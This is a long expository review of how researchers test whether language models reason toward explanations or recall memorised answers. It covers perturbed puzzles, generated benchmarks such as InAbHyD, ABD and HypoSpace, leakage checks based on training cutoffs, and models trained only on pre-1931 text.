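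The puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, shows why a correct answer after a deletion need not come from memory. The deleted third example was the only one containing *hoti* ("is"), a word needed for two of the eight questions. Gemini scored 88%, or seven of the eight questions, both before and after the deletion, so it must have answered at least one of the two damaged questions correctly. It could have recalled the published solution, or known some Pali. But one of the damaged questions asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the puzzle supplies the words for "king", "village" and "god". A solver with good abductive reasoning could infer that the remaining word means "is" and then use it to answer the other question.

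Majmudar and Filatova put more weight on 21 puzzles that Gemini, acting as a judge, had said a deletion made unsolvable. Gemini scored at least as well on these after the deletion, though on one it scored zero both times. On the Cherokee puzzle its score rose from 70% to 90%, which is odd if the model needed the deleted example. However, on a puzzle about the language Ulwa, deleting an example that Gemini considered unnecessary lowered its score from 100% to 60%. Each version was run only once, so swings of this size are weak evidence of recall. Majmudar and Filatova say that their method cannot separate memorisation from other kinds of inference.

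The finding about withholding answers is clearer. Across 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 never declined to answer because of a deletion, while Gemini did so on two and Claude on 21. Claude declined almost equally often after random and targeted deletions, so its refusals did not track how much damage the deletion had done.

### Reversing a rule

In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 short problems in which a small change in a rule can change what explains an observation. In one, the rule is that everything that was in the bag is white, and the observation is that these balls are white. The hypothesis that the balls were in the bag explains their colour. If the rule is instead that all white things were in the bag, it follows that the balls were in the bag, but this no longer explains why they are white, so the correct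 choice is "Neither is a good explanation".

GPT-4 got 41.7% right, where guessing gives 33%. It missed all 108 problems whose answer was "neither". On the reversed rule about the bag and other problems of the same form, it always chose the statement that followed logically, so it seems to have treated a request for an explanation as a request for a deduction. Showing the models eight solved problems raised the score of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 37% to 75%, which suggests Llama had misunderstood the task. But the eight examples covered all eight logical patterns in the test, so Llama could instead have matched each problem to an example and copied the answer. With the same examples, GPT-4's score fell to 29%.

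The problems also test for belief bias, the tendency to judge an inference by whether its content is believable. Some rules fit common sense (everyone who had a fun time is smiling), and others contradict it (everything made in the sweet restaurant is spicy). Both groups use the same logical patterns, so accuracy should be the same. GPT-4 scored 47% with believable rules and 35% with unbelievable ones, a difference of eight questions out of 66. Chance could produce a gap of that size, but all four models did better with believable rules, both with and without solved examples. Belief bias is a mistake here because the problem requires the model to accept the rule, whereas a doctor would be right to use background knowledge to doubt an implausible rule about a disease.

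These models are old, and a limit of ten tokens per answer left them no room to reason in writing. Newer models handle unfamiliar content better, at least in deduction. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5 judged every syllogism correctly when long random symbols replaced the usual terms, though it gave wrong explanations for 25 of those judgements. Abduction may be harder. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini were nearly perfect at predicting the effect of a change to a program, but got less than half right when they first had to infer hidden conditions from what the program had done.

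### Is the altered problem simply harder?

Wu and colleagues attribute a drop in performance to reliance on the usual version only if the altered version is equally hard. Researchers have debated at length whether altered analogy problems meet that condition. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of their analogy problems. In a typical problem, *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, and the solver has to say what *i j k l* becomes. Most people answer *i j k m*. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was relying on recall, so they rewrote the problems with a scrambled alphabet. They also tested people to check that the new problems were fair.

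Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabets more systematically. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant while that of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. They also altered grids of digits in which the solver must fill a blank:

| | Blank in the last cell | Blank elsewhere | Symbols instead of digits |
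|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a scrambled alphabet requires the solver to count letter positions, which language models do badly. They attributed the drop to poor counting rather than poor analogical reasoning. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions and did about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell answered that a solver can see which letter follows *b* in a scrambled alphabet without knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. They added that the code helped less with sorting letters and repairing sequences.

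The code result shows that GPT-4 could solve many of the scrambled problems, so its earlier failures did not prove that it lacked the ability. But the code also turned the scrambled letters into ordinary numbers, which made the problem familiar again. Counting doesn't explain the grid results, because moving the blank adds no counting. GPT-4's score fell 33 points when the blank moved, a change that people handled easily, but barely fell when symbols replaced the digits. Its skill seems to have depended more on where the blank was than on what filled the cells.

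In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb's scrambled problems to five newer models. GPT-5.4 scored 99.2%, and 97.3% on a harder version with gaps of two letters. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored 58.7% and 29.5%. People in Webb's study averaged 51.5% on the harder version. A difficulty that the 2024 models shared was therefore not a permanent limit of language models. However, the scrambled alphabet has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. Testers should shuffle the letters again, which would be easy to do.

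The most direct control for difficulty is what Wu and colleagues call a counterfactual comprehension check, a simple separate question about the altered rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. Lewis and Mitchell asked for the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet. Where letters had moved, GPT-4 got 100% of the next letters and 97% of the previous ones, so misunderstanding the alphabets does not explain its failures on the problems that used them. GPT-3 got only 82% of the next letters, so misunderstanding could explain some of its drop. Small errors also build up over several steps. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each step right will complete five steps correctly only 86% of the time.

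Testing people on the same problems is a useful second control, but the check on the model itself matters more, because what is easy for people may be hard for a model, as the vertical text shows.

### What a changed diagnosis shows

A comprehension check for the car puzzle would be a separate question about whether a failed starter makes the headlights dim. If a model answers no but still blames the battery when the headlights are bright, it has the relevant fact and isn't using it. If it answers yes, it lacks background knowledge, and its wrong diagnosis is weak evidence about how it compares explanations.

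If a model passes the check and switches to the starter, its preference depends on the evidence. But it may not have compared the two explanations. Repair guides also link a click and bright headlights with a bad starter, so the model could have replaced one familiar pattern with another. Combining clues makes this less likely. Ten yes-or-no clues give 1,024 combinations, and a model that answers a random sample of them correctly is unlikely to have a stored answer for each.

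The model could instead have learned how strongly each clue favours each fault and be adding these weights up. That is hardly a shortcut, since Bayes' rule does much the same when the clues are independent. A harder test uses clues that change each other's meaning. A battery fitted yesterday is evidence against a flat battery, but much weaker evidence if the driver left the headlights on all night. A model that gives each clue a fixed weight will misjudge some of these cases, while one that works out what each fault would lead to should get them right.

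## Invented worlds with rules no text contains

Problems that use a shuffled alphabet or a car with bright headlights are still variations on published ones, and a model may have learned the variations too. A tester can instead have a program invent the facts and the rules behind them. The program draws rules at random, works out what follows from them, hides one or more of the rules, shows the model the rest, and asks it to supply what is missing. The program keeps the hidden rules, so it can mark the answer without a human judge, and each run produces a new question.

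There are far too many of these questions for a lookup table. For example, a world might have ten objects, each of which can have either of two properties and stand in either of two relations to each of the ten. That makes 220 statements that can be true or false, and so 2<sup>220</sup>, or about 10<sup>66</sup>, possible worlds. A model could still answer correctly by using a familiar method or a surface cue, depending on how the program builds the worlds and scores the answers.

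### Filling gaps in a tree of categories

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) uses made-up categories such as dalpists and gergits. The categories in its benchmark, InAbHyD, form a tree, just as every ragdoll is a cat and every cat is a feline. A program gives each category some members and properties, then removes some of the statements. In one question, dalpists are liquid, rainy and brown, and so is Jerry. The missing statement is that Jerry is a dalpist. This resembles diagnosis, with the category as the illness and its properties as the symptoms. Other questions leave out a general rule, such as that dalpists are rainy, or a link between two categories.

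Sun and Saparov mark the answers in three ways. Weak accuracy counts an answer as right if its hypotheses explain every observation. Strong accuracy requires exactly the statements that the program removed. The third measure is a quality score based on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories are better, other things being equal:

$$q(H)=\frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}n(h)}{\frac{1}{|H^*|}\sum_{h^*\in H^*}n(h^*)}$$

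Here H is the model's list of hypotheses, H* is the list of removed statements, |H| is the number of hypotheses in H, and n(h) is the number of times h appears in the proofs of the observations. The model's list scores zero if it leaves any observation unexplained.

Suppose that gergits and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist, that Amy and Pamela are gergits, and that Jerry is a sarper. All three are rainy. The program removed the statement that all dalpists are rainy, which appears in three proofs, so the bottom of the fraction is 3. Three possible answers score as follows:

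| Hypotheses | Uses in proofs | Average | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dalpists are rainy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| All gergits are rainy; all sarpers are rainy | 2 + 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Amy is rainy; Pamela is rainy; Jerry is rainy | 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

All three answers cover the same observations, so they get the same weak accuracy score, even though the last one just repeats the evidence. Only the first predicts anything about a dalpist who is neither a gergit nor a sarper. With ten rainy dalpists instead of three, the bare list would score 0.1.

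The formula penalises answers that are too narrow, but not ones that are too broad. In one published question, Nicole, Sharon and Raymond are all gergits and all "moderate", and the removed rule is that gergits are moderate. Since gergits are dalpists, "all dalpists are moderate" explains the same three observations and gets the same quality score. Strong accuracy marks it wrong, and there is a good reason to, which the formula doesn't capture. The question lists eight dalpists, three of them gergits. If all eight were moderate and someone had picked three at random to report, the chance of picking exactly the three gergits would be 1 in 56.

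Sun and Saparov tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3. With one missing statement and the simplest tree, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. With several missing statements, most models fell from above 80% to below 50% when the tree gained a second level. The average number of statements rose only from 3 to 3.5, which is too little to explain the drop. If a model got each statement right independently, an 80% success rate with 3 statements would imply 77% with 3.5. On the deepest trees, every model explained all the observations in at least 20% of questions, but strong accuracy and quality were very low. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B throughout, though their strong accuracy also fell well below their weak accuracy.

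The most common error at every depth was to add unnecessary hypotheses. For example, a model would write that every gomper is rainy and then add that every dropant is rainy, which already follows because dropants are gompers. Sometimes a model reversed a rule, writing that rompuses are dalpists when the evidence showed that dalpists are rompuses.

To check the quality score, Sun and Saparov had three people with graduate-level science degrees choose the best of three hypotheses for each of 100 questions. The score agreed with the majority 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a simple rule based on length. But Sun and Saparov had told the annotators to pick the most concise hypothesis that explained the observations. The agreement therefore shows that the score tracks what people regard as concise, but it doesn't show that people find concise explanations more believable.

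### Finding a rule for the exceptions

*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether models can find a pattern in the exceptions to a general rule. Each question describes several small worlds of 9 to 12 objects, along with a rule that some of the objects break. The properties and relations are named with letters. In everyday words, a rule might be "anyone who works beside a smoker has a cough", and in one world Ann works beside a smoker but has no cough. The model must write a single formula that picks out exceptions in every world, such as "anyone with a sibling in the group". The program Z3 then checks whether the rule holds for all the other objects.

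A model could always pass this check by declaring everyone an exception. Batzoglou therefore also measures how many exceptions a formula α marks beyond the smallest number that would work:

$$\text{Gap}(\alpha)=\text{Cost}(\alpha)-\text{OptCost}$$

Cost is the number of objects that α marks as exceptions, summed over the worlds. OptCost is the minimum Z3 finds when it can freely choose the exceptions in each world, without a formula.

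The benchmark has 600 questions in three settings. In the "full" setting, the model sees every fact about each world. In the other two, some facts about relations are unknown. The "partial" setting accepts a formula if it works for at least one way of filling in the unknown facts, and the "skeptical" setting accepts it only if it works for every way. Batzoglou tested 11 models between January and March 2026, then tried each formula on five fresh worlds that the model had not seen. These are the results for five of them, with gaps per world and formula size measured in symbols:

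| Model | Valid, worlds shown | Gap, worlds shown | Valid, fresh worlds | Gap, fresh worlds | Formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 1.05 | 62.2% | 2.24 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 1.30 | 69.7% | 2.37 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 1.55 | 80.6% | 2.64 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 1.51 | 82.2% | 2.54 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 0.42 | 24.8% | 1.37 | 65.9 |

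In the full and partial settings, the gap roughly doubled on fresh worlds. Claude's rose from 1.26 to 2.66 in the full setting and from 1.02 to 2.09 in the partial one. In the skeptical setting, formulas that stayed valid became only slightly less economical, but many became invalid. Of Claude's formulas, 49% were valid on the fresh worlds, down from 99% on the worlds it was shown.

A model can have a gap above zero without having missed a better rule, because the minimum is set by choosing exceptions freely, and there may be no single formula that matches those choices. Batzoglou's program builds each set of worlds around a particular formula. His figures imply that this formula averages about 0.5 exceptions per world above the minimum, so roughly half of Claude's gap on the worlds shown would remain even if Claude had found the formula.

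GPT-5.4's results show why a test needs fresh worlds. The model marked the fewest exceptions on the worlds it was shown, but its formulas were very long, and Batzoglou attributes the low number of exceptions to splitting the worlds into separate cases. Three-quarters of its formulas failed on fresh worlds. Across all the models, valid formulas that were at most as long as the program's own stayed valid on fresh worlds 85% of the time, compared with 28% for longer ones. Harman thought that an explanation is worse if someone has tailored it to fit the facts, and a tester can measure that tailoring here by checking the formulas on fresh worlds.

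ABD tests only part of explanatory reasoning. "Anyone with a sibling in the group" may correctly pick out the people without a cough, but it gives no reason why having a sibling would prevent a cough. When letters replace the words, no such reason is available. The task is closer to finding a compact description of the exceptions than to explaining them.

### When several explanations fit

A model that submits one answer to InAbHyD or ABD gets no credit for knowing that other hypotheses also fit. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses worlds small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits the evidence. In one task, the model is given a top view of which squares of a grid hold blocks and has to propose how high each pile is. If three squares hold blocks and each pile can be one to three blocks high, 27 arrangements fit. The other tasks use causal diagrams and logical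 formulas about inherited traits.

The model makes as many proposals as there are hypotheses that fit. Validity is the share of proposals that match the evidence, and uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier one. Recovery combines the two:

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{\text{number of different valid hypotheses proposed}}{\text{number of hypotheses that fit the evidence}}$$

GPT-5 recovered 98.8% of the block arrangements when there were 27 to find. Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 larger sets of 160 causal diagrams or 125 block arrangements. Every proposal was still valid, but the models recovered only 58% to 79% of the possibilities because they repeated proposals.

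Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to mode collapse, in which a model keeps returning to a few favourite answers. They support the idea with a formula for the expected recovery from N independent draws:

$$E[\text{Recovery}]=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{h}\left[1-(1-p(h))^N\right]$$

Here M is the number of hypotheses that fit and p(h) is the chance of proposing h on any one draw. Expected recovery is lower when a few hypotheses are likelier than the rest, but repeats are common even when all are equally likely. In that case, if N equals M, expected recovery is only about 63%. GPT-5 recovered 71% of the causal diagrams and 75% of the block arrangements, more than expected from independent draws with equal probabilities. Its prompt included its earlier proposals, so the repeats may show that it failed to check a long list rather than that it could think of only a few hypotheses.

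The evidence for favourites is better in the task about inherited traits. In one comparison, GPT-5 found 61% of the simpler valid formulas, but neither it nor the other six models found any of the more complex ones. When the prompt specified how complex each proposal should be, Grok 4 found 17% of the more complex formulas.

A model that prefers simple hypotheses could still propose more of them than it needs, as models do in InAbHyD. "Amy is rainy" is simpler than a rule about a whole category, so a model that prefers short statements could list many of them where fewer hypotheses would do. It would take a direct test to show whether this preference is the cause, since the two benchmarks measure simplicity differently.

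He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, do without an answer key. They object that inference to the best explanation doesn't specify what "best" means, so the key often reflects an annotator's taste. In their scheme a hypothesis is a small computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and the model keeps proposing new ones until it has made three bad proposals. GEAR scores the set in three ways:

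- Consistency: a hypothesis must reproduce every observation.
- Generalizability: a hypothesis is better if it gives predictions for more of a sample of inputs.
- Diversity: the hypotheses in the set should make different predictions.

Two formulas measure diversity. Let S be the sample of inputs and let P<sub>f</sub> be the set of input–output pairs that hypothesis f predicts on it. Then

$$\gamma=\frac{\left|\bigcup_f P_f\right|}{|S|},\qquad d(f_1,f_2)=1-\frac{|P_{f_1}\cap P_{f_2}|}{|P_{f_1}\cup P_{f_2}|}$$

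The first, γ, is the average number of different predictions per input. The second is the distance between two hypotheses, and β is its average over all pairs. Suppose one hypothesis predicts 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and the other predicts 1, 2 and 2. Together they make four different predictions for three inputs, so γ is 4/3. They share two of the four, so β is 1/2.

He and his colleagues applied GEAR to nine models and 1,500 problems. Only about 20% of the hypotheses from models with around 70 billion weights were consistent with the observations. They found that marking against a single reference answer would reject about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses. This supports the earlier suspicion that AbductionBench's marking makes models look worse at writing explanations than they are.

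But GEAR's three measures can give the highest possible scores to hypotheses that explain nothing. Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all produce 1. One hypothesis gives 1 for those three inputs and 7 for every other input, and a second is the same except that it gives 8 instead of 7. Both are consistent with the observations, both make a prediction for every input, and they disagree about every new input, so they get top scores on any sample of new inputs. GEAR avoids the vagueness of "best" by leaving out the comparison that would rule out such hypotheses.

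Salimi and colleagues criticise GEAR for covering only subjects where a hypothesis can be written as a computer program, and for having no task in which a model chooses among candidate hypotheses. The problems that He and colleagues used with GEAR also came from four existing public benchmarks. GEAR is a way of scoring answers, so a tester who wants to rule out retrieval still needs new problems to use it on.

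### Noticing a change and identifying it

Another approach secretly changes the rules of a system that the model knows well. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, do this with formal systems such as the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for computing with functions. Their framework, Elenchos, gives a model the original system and a second one that may have different rules. The model must decide whether the rules have changed and, if so, which changes account for the difference in behaviour.

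Models often recognised that the rules had changed but had trouble working out how. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. More reasoning before answering helped only modestly, a result Steiglechner and colleagues treat as preliminary.

Part of the difference between noticing a change and identifying it comes from the questions themselves. One unexpected result is enough to show that something has changed, and a guess between "changed" and "unchanged" has a good chance of being right, whereas naming the cause means choosing among many possible changes. Even so, only identifying the change calls for an explanation. The possibility that nothing has changed is also useful, because it lets a model withhold an explanation when there is nothing to explain.

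A model might also fail to identify a changed rule because it can't work with unfamiliar rules at all. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests for this by changing the rules of arithmetic in nine ways, then either stating the new rule in the question or leaving the model to infer it from examples. Models did well when the rule was stated and struggled when they had to infer it, so they could use the rules but had difficulty finding them.

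### Accurate orbits without gravitation

Successful predictions can also be misleading. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the paths of planets. It learned from sequences of positions, so it could not have recalled the physics from a textbook. Its predictions were very accurate.

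The team then tested whether the network had recovered Newton's mechanics. Newton's law of gravitation states that the force between two bodies grows with their masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them:

$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}$$

When the researchers trained the network further to predict the force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. They also found that when the network extrapolated, it showed little tendency to rely on the quantities that determine motion in Newton's theory.

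Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton explained them, and Newton could derive Kepler's laws from his own. The network seems to have learned something like Kepler's description without Newton's explanation. A model that only has to continue an orbit can do so from the orbit's shape, without any concept of force, which makes this result less surprising. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that gravitational forces did not emerge inside the network even after training on 20 billion tokens, and investigates why.

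A large language model, by contrast, can recite Newton's law from its training text whether or not it could have found the law in the data, so the experiment doesn't show what language models can discover. It does show that a long run of correct predictions is weak evidence that a system has an explanation, unless some of the predictions concern situations where a description of past patterns would fail. Fresh worlds in ABD provide such situations to a limited extent, since they expose formulas that fit only the cases shown.

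### Familiar templates and missing background

A model may be able to solve a new question with a familiar method. When an InAbHyD question has one missing property rule, the published algorithm always attaches that rule to the category at the top of the tree. A model could therefore get all of these questions right by naming the top category, without considering alternatives. The models probably didn't rely entirely on this shortcut, because their accuracy on these questions fell as the trees grew deeper. Questions with several missing statements are a better test, since those statements come from different levels of the tree.

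Batzoglou took more care to rule out shortcuts. His program collects simple formulas that might work by accident, including some that models had written before, and adds worlds in which they fail. It rejects the question if any of them still work. But the program takes most of its hidden formulas from a library of templates, and each of the 600 questions uses one of seven basic rules.

Public generators also make it easy to train for a benchmark. Sun and Saparov's code can produce as many questions as anyone wants, so a developer could train a model on a million of them. That might raise its scores across the whole benchmark, as training on half of MuSR did for Olmo 3. Smaller models that He and colleagues trained on GEAR's scores improved on standard abduction benchmarks. After such training, a model's score would no longer show how it handles an unfamiliar kind of problem.

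Another weakness is that these tests measure simplicity in ways that depend on the available vocabulary. InAbHyD counts hypotheses and how often each is used, ABD counts exceptions and the symbols in a formula, and HypoSpace counts parts such as logical operators or arrows in a diagram. If InAbHyD had a word for "gergit or sarper", a model could replace two rules with one and double its score in the earlier example without learning anything more about the world. InAbHyD is also designed so that the simplest answer is correct. This makes marking possible, but it rewards a preference for simplicity that Crick considered dangerous in biology.

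The invented words that prevent recall also remove most of the background knowledge that inference to the best explanation depends on. Sun and Saparov see this as an advantage, because tests based on everyday stories mix reasoning with common sense. They are right that a failure on InAbHyD is hard to blame on a missing fact, since the question supplies all the facts. But nobody can judge whether "dalpists are rainy" is plausible, fits with other knowledge or describes a believable mechanism. InAbHyD therefore never requires a model to estimate a probability from background knowledge, as a mechanic has to. Sun and Saparov don't claim that success on it implies success on real tasks.

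One case in HypoSpace shows how hard it is to let a model use background knowledge without also letting it recall the answer. Chen and colleagues took published results on which combinations of six yeast genes a cell can survive without, and removed the genes' names. GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered every hypothesis that fitted the data, while Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o proposed none that did. With the names restored, a model could use what it knows about yeast to judge which hypotheses are biologically plausible, but it could also recall the original study's findings.

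## Separating training from discovery by date

Testers can use dates to rule out recall of an answer while leaving a model its background knowledge. A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text was meant to enter its training data, so a finding that appeared later should not be in that data. Some testers ask ordinary models about findings newer than their cutoffs. Others train a model only on old text and ask it for discoveries that people made later.

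### Forecasting research results

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into a set of questions called CUSP. One question is how a drug could strengthen the effect of opioid painkillers without also affecting breathing and the heart. The published answer was a drug that makes the opioid receptor favour releasing a molecule called GTP over binding it. GPT-5.4 chose a different option, a drug that activates the receptor only weakly.

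GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time for advances published after its training cutoff. When it had to propose a method itself, it averaged 5 out of 10. It scored 49%, no better than chance, when predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date. The 49% is weak evidence about explanatory reasoning, because the date also depends on funding, luck and how many people are working on the problem. Choosing a method is closer to hypothesis selection, but measuring how much of the 79% comes from the wording of the options would require a run with the options alone, like the one on ART.

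To guard against leakage, the team checked publication dates on several platforms and had another model look for clues that could only come from hindsight. They also compared each model's accuracy on advances from before and after its cutoff. GPT-5.4's accuracy on methods was 83% before and 79% after, so recall of the papers can't explain much of its score. The yes-or-no questions are less informative on this point because GPT-5.4 showed no sign of recall even on advances it could have read about, scoring about 50%.

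Other comparisons of this kind are harder to interpret. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that research agents do worse on papers newer than their training cutoffs, and concludes that they can't yet extrapolate well enough to drive discovery independently. But its test pool has only 30 papers, and the newer ones may be harder. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found a gap of 1.6 percentage points between GPT-4.1's success rates in earlier and later periods, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. It doesn't conclude from this that its benchmark is free of contamination, partly because a stated cutoff doesn't show which documents a model was trained on.

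### When did the answer become public?

The date on a record may differ from the date when people learned the outcome. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models to predict which Phase 3 cancer trials would run to completion. The score is the chance that a model rates a random completed trial above a random stopped one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 675 older trials, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.84. On 136 trials whose official status became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff of 1 December 2025, they scored 0.72 and 0.65. Recall may explain much of the drop, but Fezzi chose the older trials only from those with posted results, so the two groups could also differ in difficulty.

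A common check groups trials by the year their results were posted and looks for a drop in the newest group. It would have missed the problem because all 675 trials, including those with the newest results, had finished collecting their main data before Claude's cutoff, and all but one had done so before GPT-5.5's. Fezzi also showed the models each trial's design without its title or registry number, and they supplied the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials, depending on the model.

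Enrolment figures in the registry also revealed some outcomes. When a trial stops early, its record shows the number of patients enrolled by then instead of the number planned. Without any model, the ratio of actual to planned enrolment scored 0.755, while planned enrolment scored 0.455. The figures above for Claude and GPT-5.5 come from prompts without the enrolment line.

Fezzi's best control compares models with different training cutoffs. Claude's training data runs to June 2026, so Claude could have seen the outcomes of trials that ended in the first half of 2026, while GPT-5.5 could not. If recall explained Claude's lead, the lead should be largest on those trials. It was 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on trials that ended too late for either model to have seen the outcomes. This is evidence against recall, but the later group has only 43 trials, nine of which stopped.

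*BioStudyBench* (2026) takes more care over dates. It uses biomedical papers that first became public after June 2026, counting preprints and early online versions, and it excluded 95 candidates because an earlier preprint existed. Web access needs similar care because date-filtered searches can still return later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested forecasts made with such search results. The average squared error was 0.24 when the pages contained no later information, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, and it fell to 0.108 when the pages strongly or directly revealed later events.

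Even a perfectly accurate date only ensures that the finding itself is new to the model. If a case report about a car with a flat battery were published tomorrow, no model would have seen it, but all of them would have seen thousands like it. A late date therefore rules out verbatim recall, but the model may still have seen a near copy or a familiar pattern. Fezzi's trials are further limited because completion isn't an explanation. Lack of efficacy or futility was the stated reason for stopping in only 16% of the stopped trials, while trouble recruiting patients was the reason in 28%.

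### General relativity with a 1911 cutoff

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test in a February talk at the Indian Institute of Science (transcribed in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT*, 2026). He suggested training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. Einstein completed that theory, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915. Hassabis thought a system that could pass was still a few years away.

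Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 would be much easier, but such instructions work poorly. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested them on three older models. Questions were hardest when later events mattered but weren't mentioned. For example, a model told that it is 2019 should forecast a normal 2020 for airlines. GPT-4o gave the answer appropriate to the cutoff on 51% of such questions, and on only 25% when the prompt also told it to think step by step. Asai and colleagues suspect that writing out the steps makes the model more likely to use later facts. When the model first restated its cutoff and listed relevant facts with their dates, it gave the appropriate answer on 66%.

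Success on these tests doesn't show that a model has lost any knowledge. Another question asks whether a named event has ever occurred, and the right answer is "no" if the event falls after the pretended cutoff. A model can answer correctly by retrieving the event's date and comparing it with the cutoff. A test for discovery requires the knowledge to be absent, because a model with knowledge of relativity can use it to work towards the theory without mentioning it.

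A model may still recognise a problem after it has been disguised. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion weights pairs of rival theories and asked which one was a reinterpretation, as Einstein's relativity was of Lorentz's earlier work. The model was right 87% of the time when the theories had their usual names and 48% when the names were replaced, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But it still got relativity right every time with the names replaced, because an expression in the theory's algebra is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

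### Models that have read only old books

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, instead trained a 13-billion-weight model, talkie, from scratch on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. One use is to ask it to come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936.

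Levine and colleagues also tried to teach their historical models Python, which was created decades after the cutoff, by showing them a few examples. The models managed only one-line programs and small edits. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The result is modest, but talkie is unlikely to have copied the answer from a book printed before 1931.

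Michael Hla built a smaller model, GPT-1900, with 3.3 billion weights, then used reinforcement learning to train it on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, although it would if light were simply a wave. In 1905 Einstein explained this by proposing that light comes in packets, or quanta. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model has to reason about why its physics fails on such evidence, and this version scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation.

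That score is weak evidence of discovery. A model can explain why a wave theory fails without proposing light quanta, and Hla chose observations that he knew had led to new physics. Another of his model cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, so he also made a stricter version.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They also built a leakage test from 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. One part measures how improbable a model finds a description of each event. For the historical models this surprise starts to rise around the cutoff, while for a modern model it stays roughly flat. The other part asks what the event was and when it happened,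 using 1,744 events that a modern model could identify. The strict mark requires the right year and some correct information, and the relaxed mark requires only the information:

| Model and cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version (1930) | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger fine-tuning set (1913) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
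| GPT-1900 (1900) | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (1875) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Low scores in the columns for later events are weak evidence against leakage when a model also scores low on earlier events. TimeCapsuleLLM shows no leakage because it can hardly recall anything. TypewriterLM recalled only 6% of the events before its cutoff, many of which its books must have covered, so it could have read about a later event and still fail the question. Talkie got no later event fully right, yet Levine and colleagues found that it contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

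### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues' own account shows that modern information is hard to keep out of historical models, which they call "contamination-free by construction". An earlier, smaller version of talkie correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. Some files carry the wrong date, and some old books come with modern introductions or footnotes. Older text-recognition software makes so many errors on scanned pages that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its output as from a human transcription. Newer software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts that aren't on the page.

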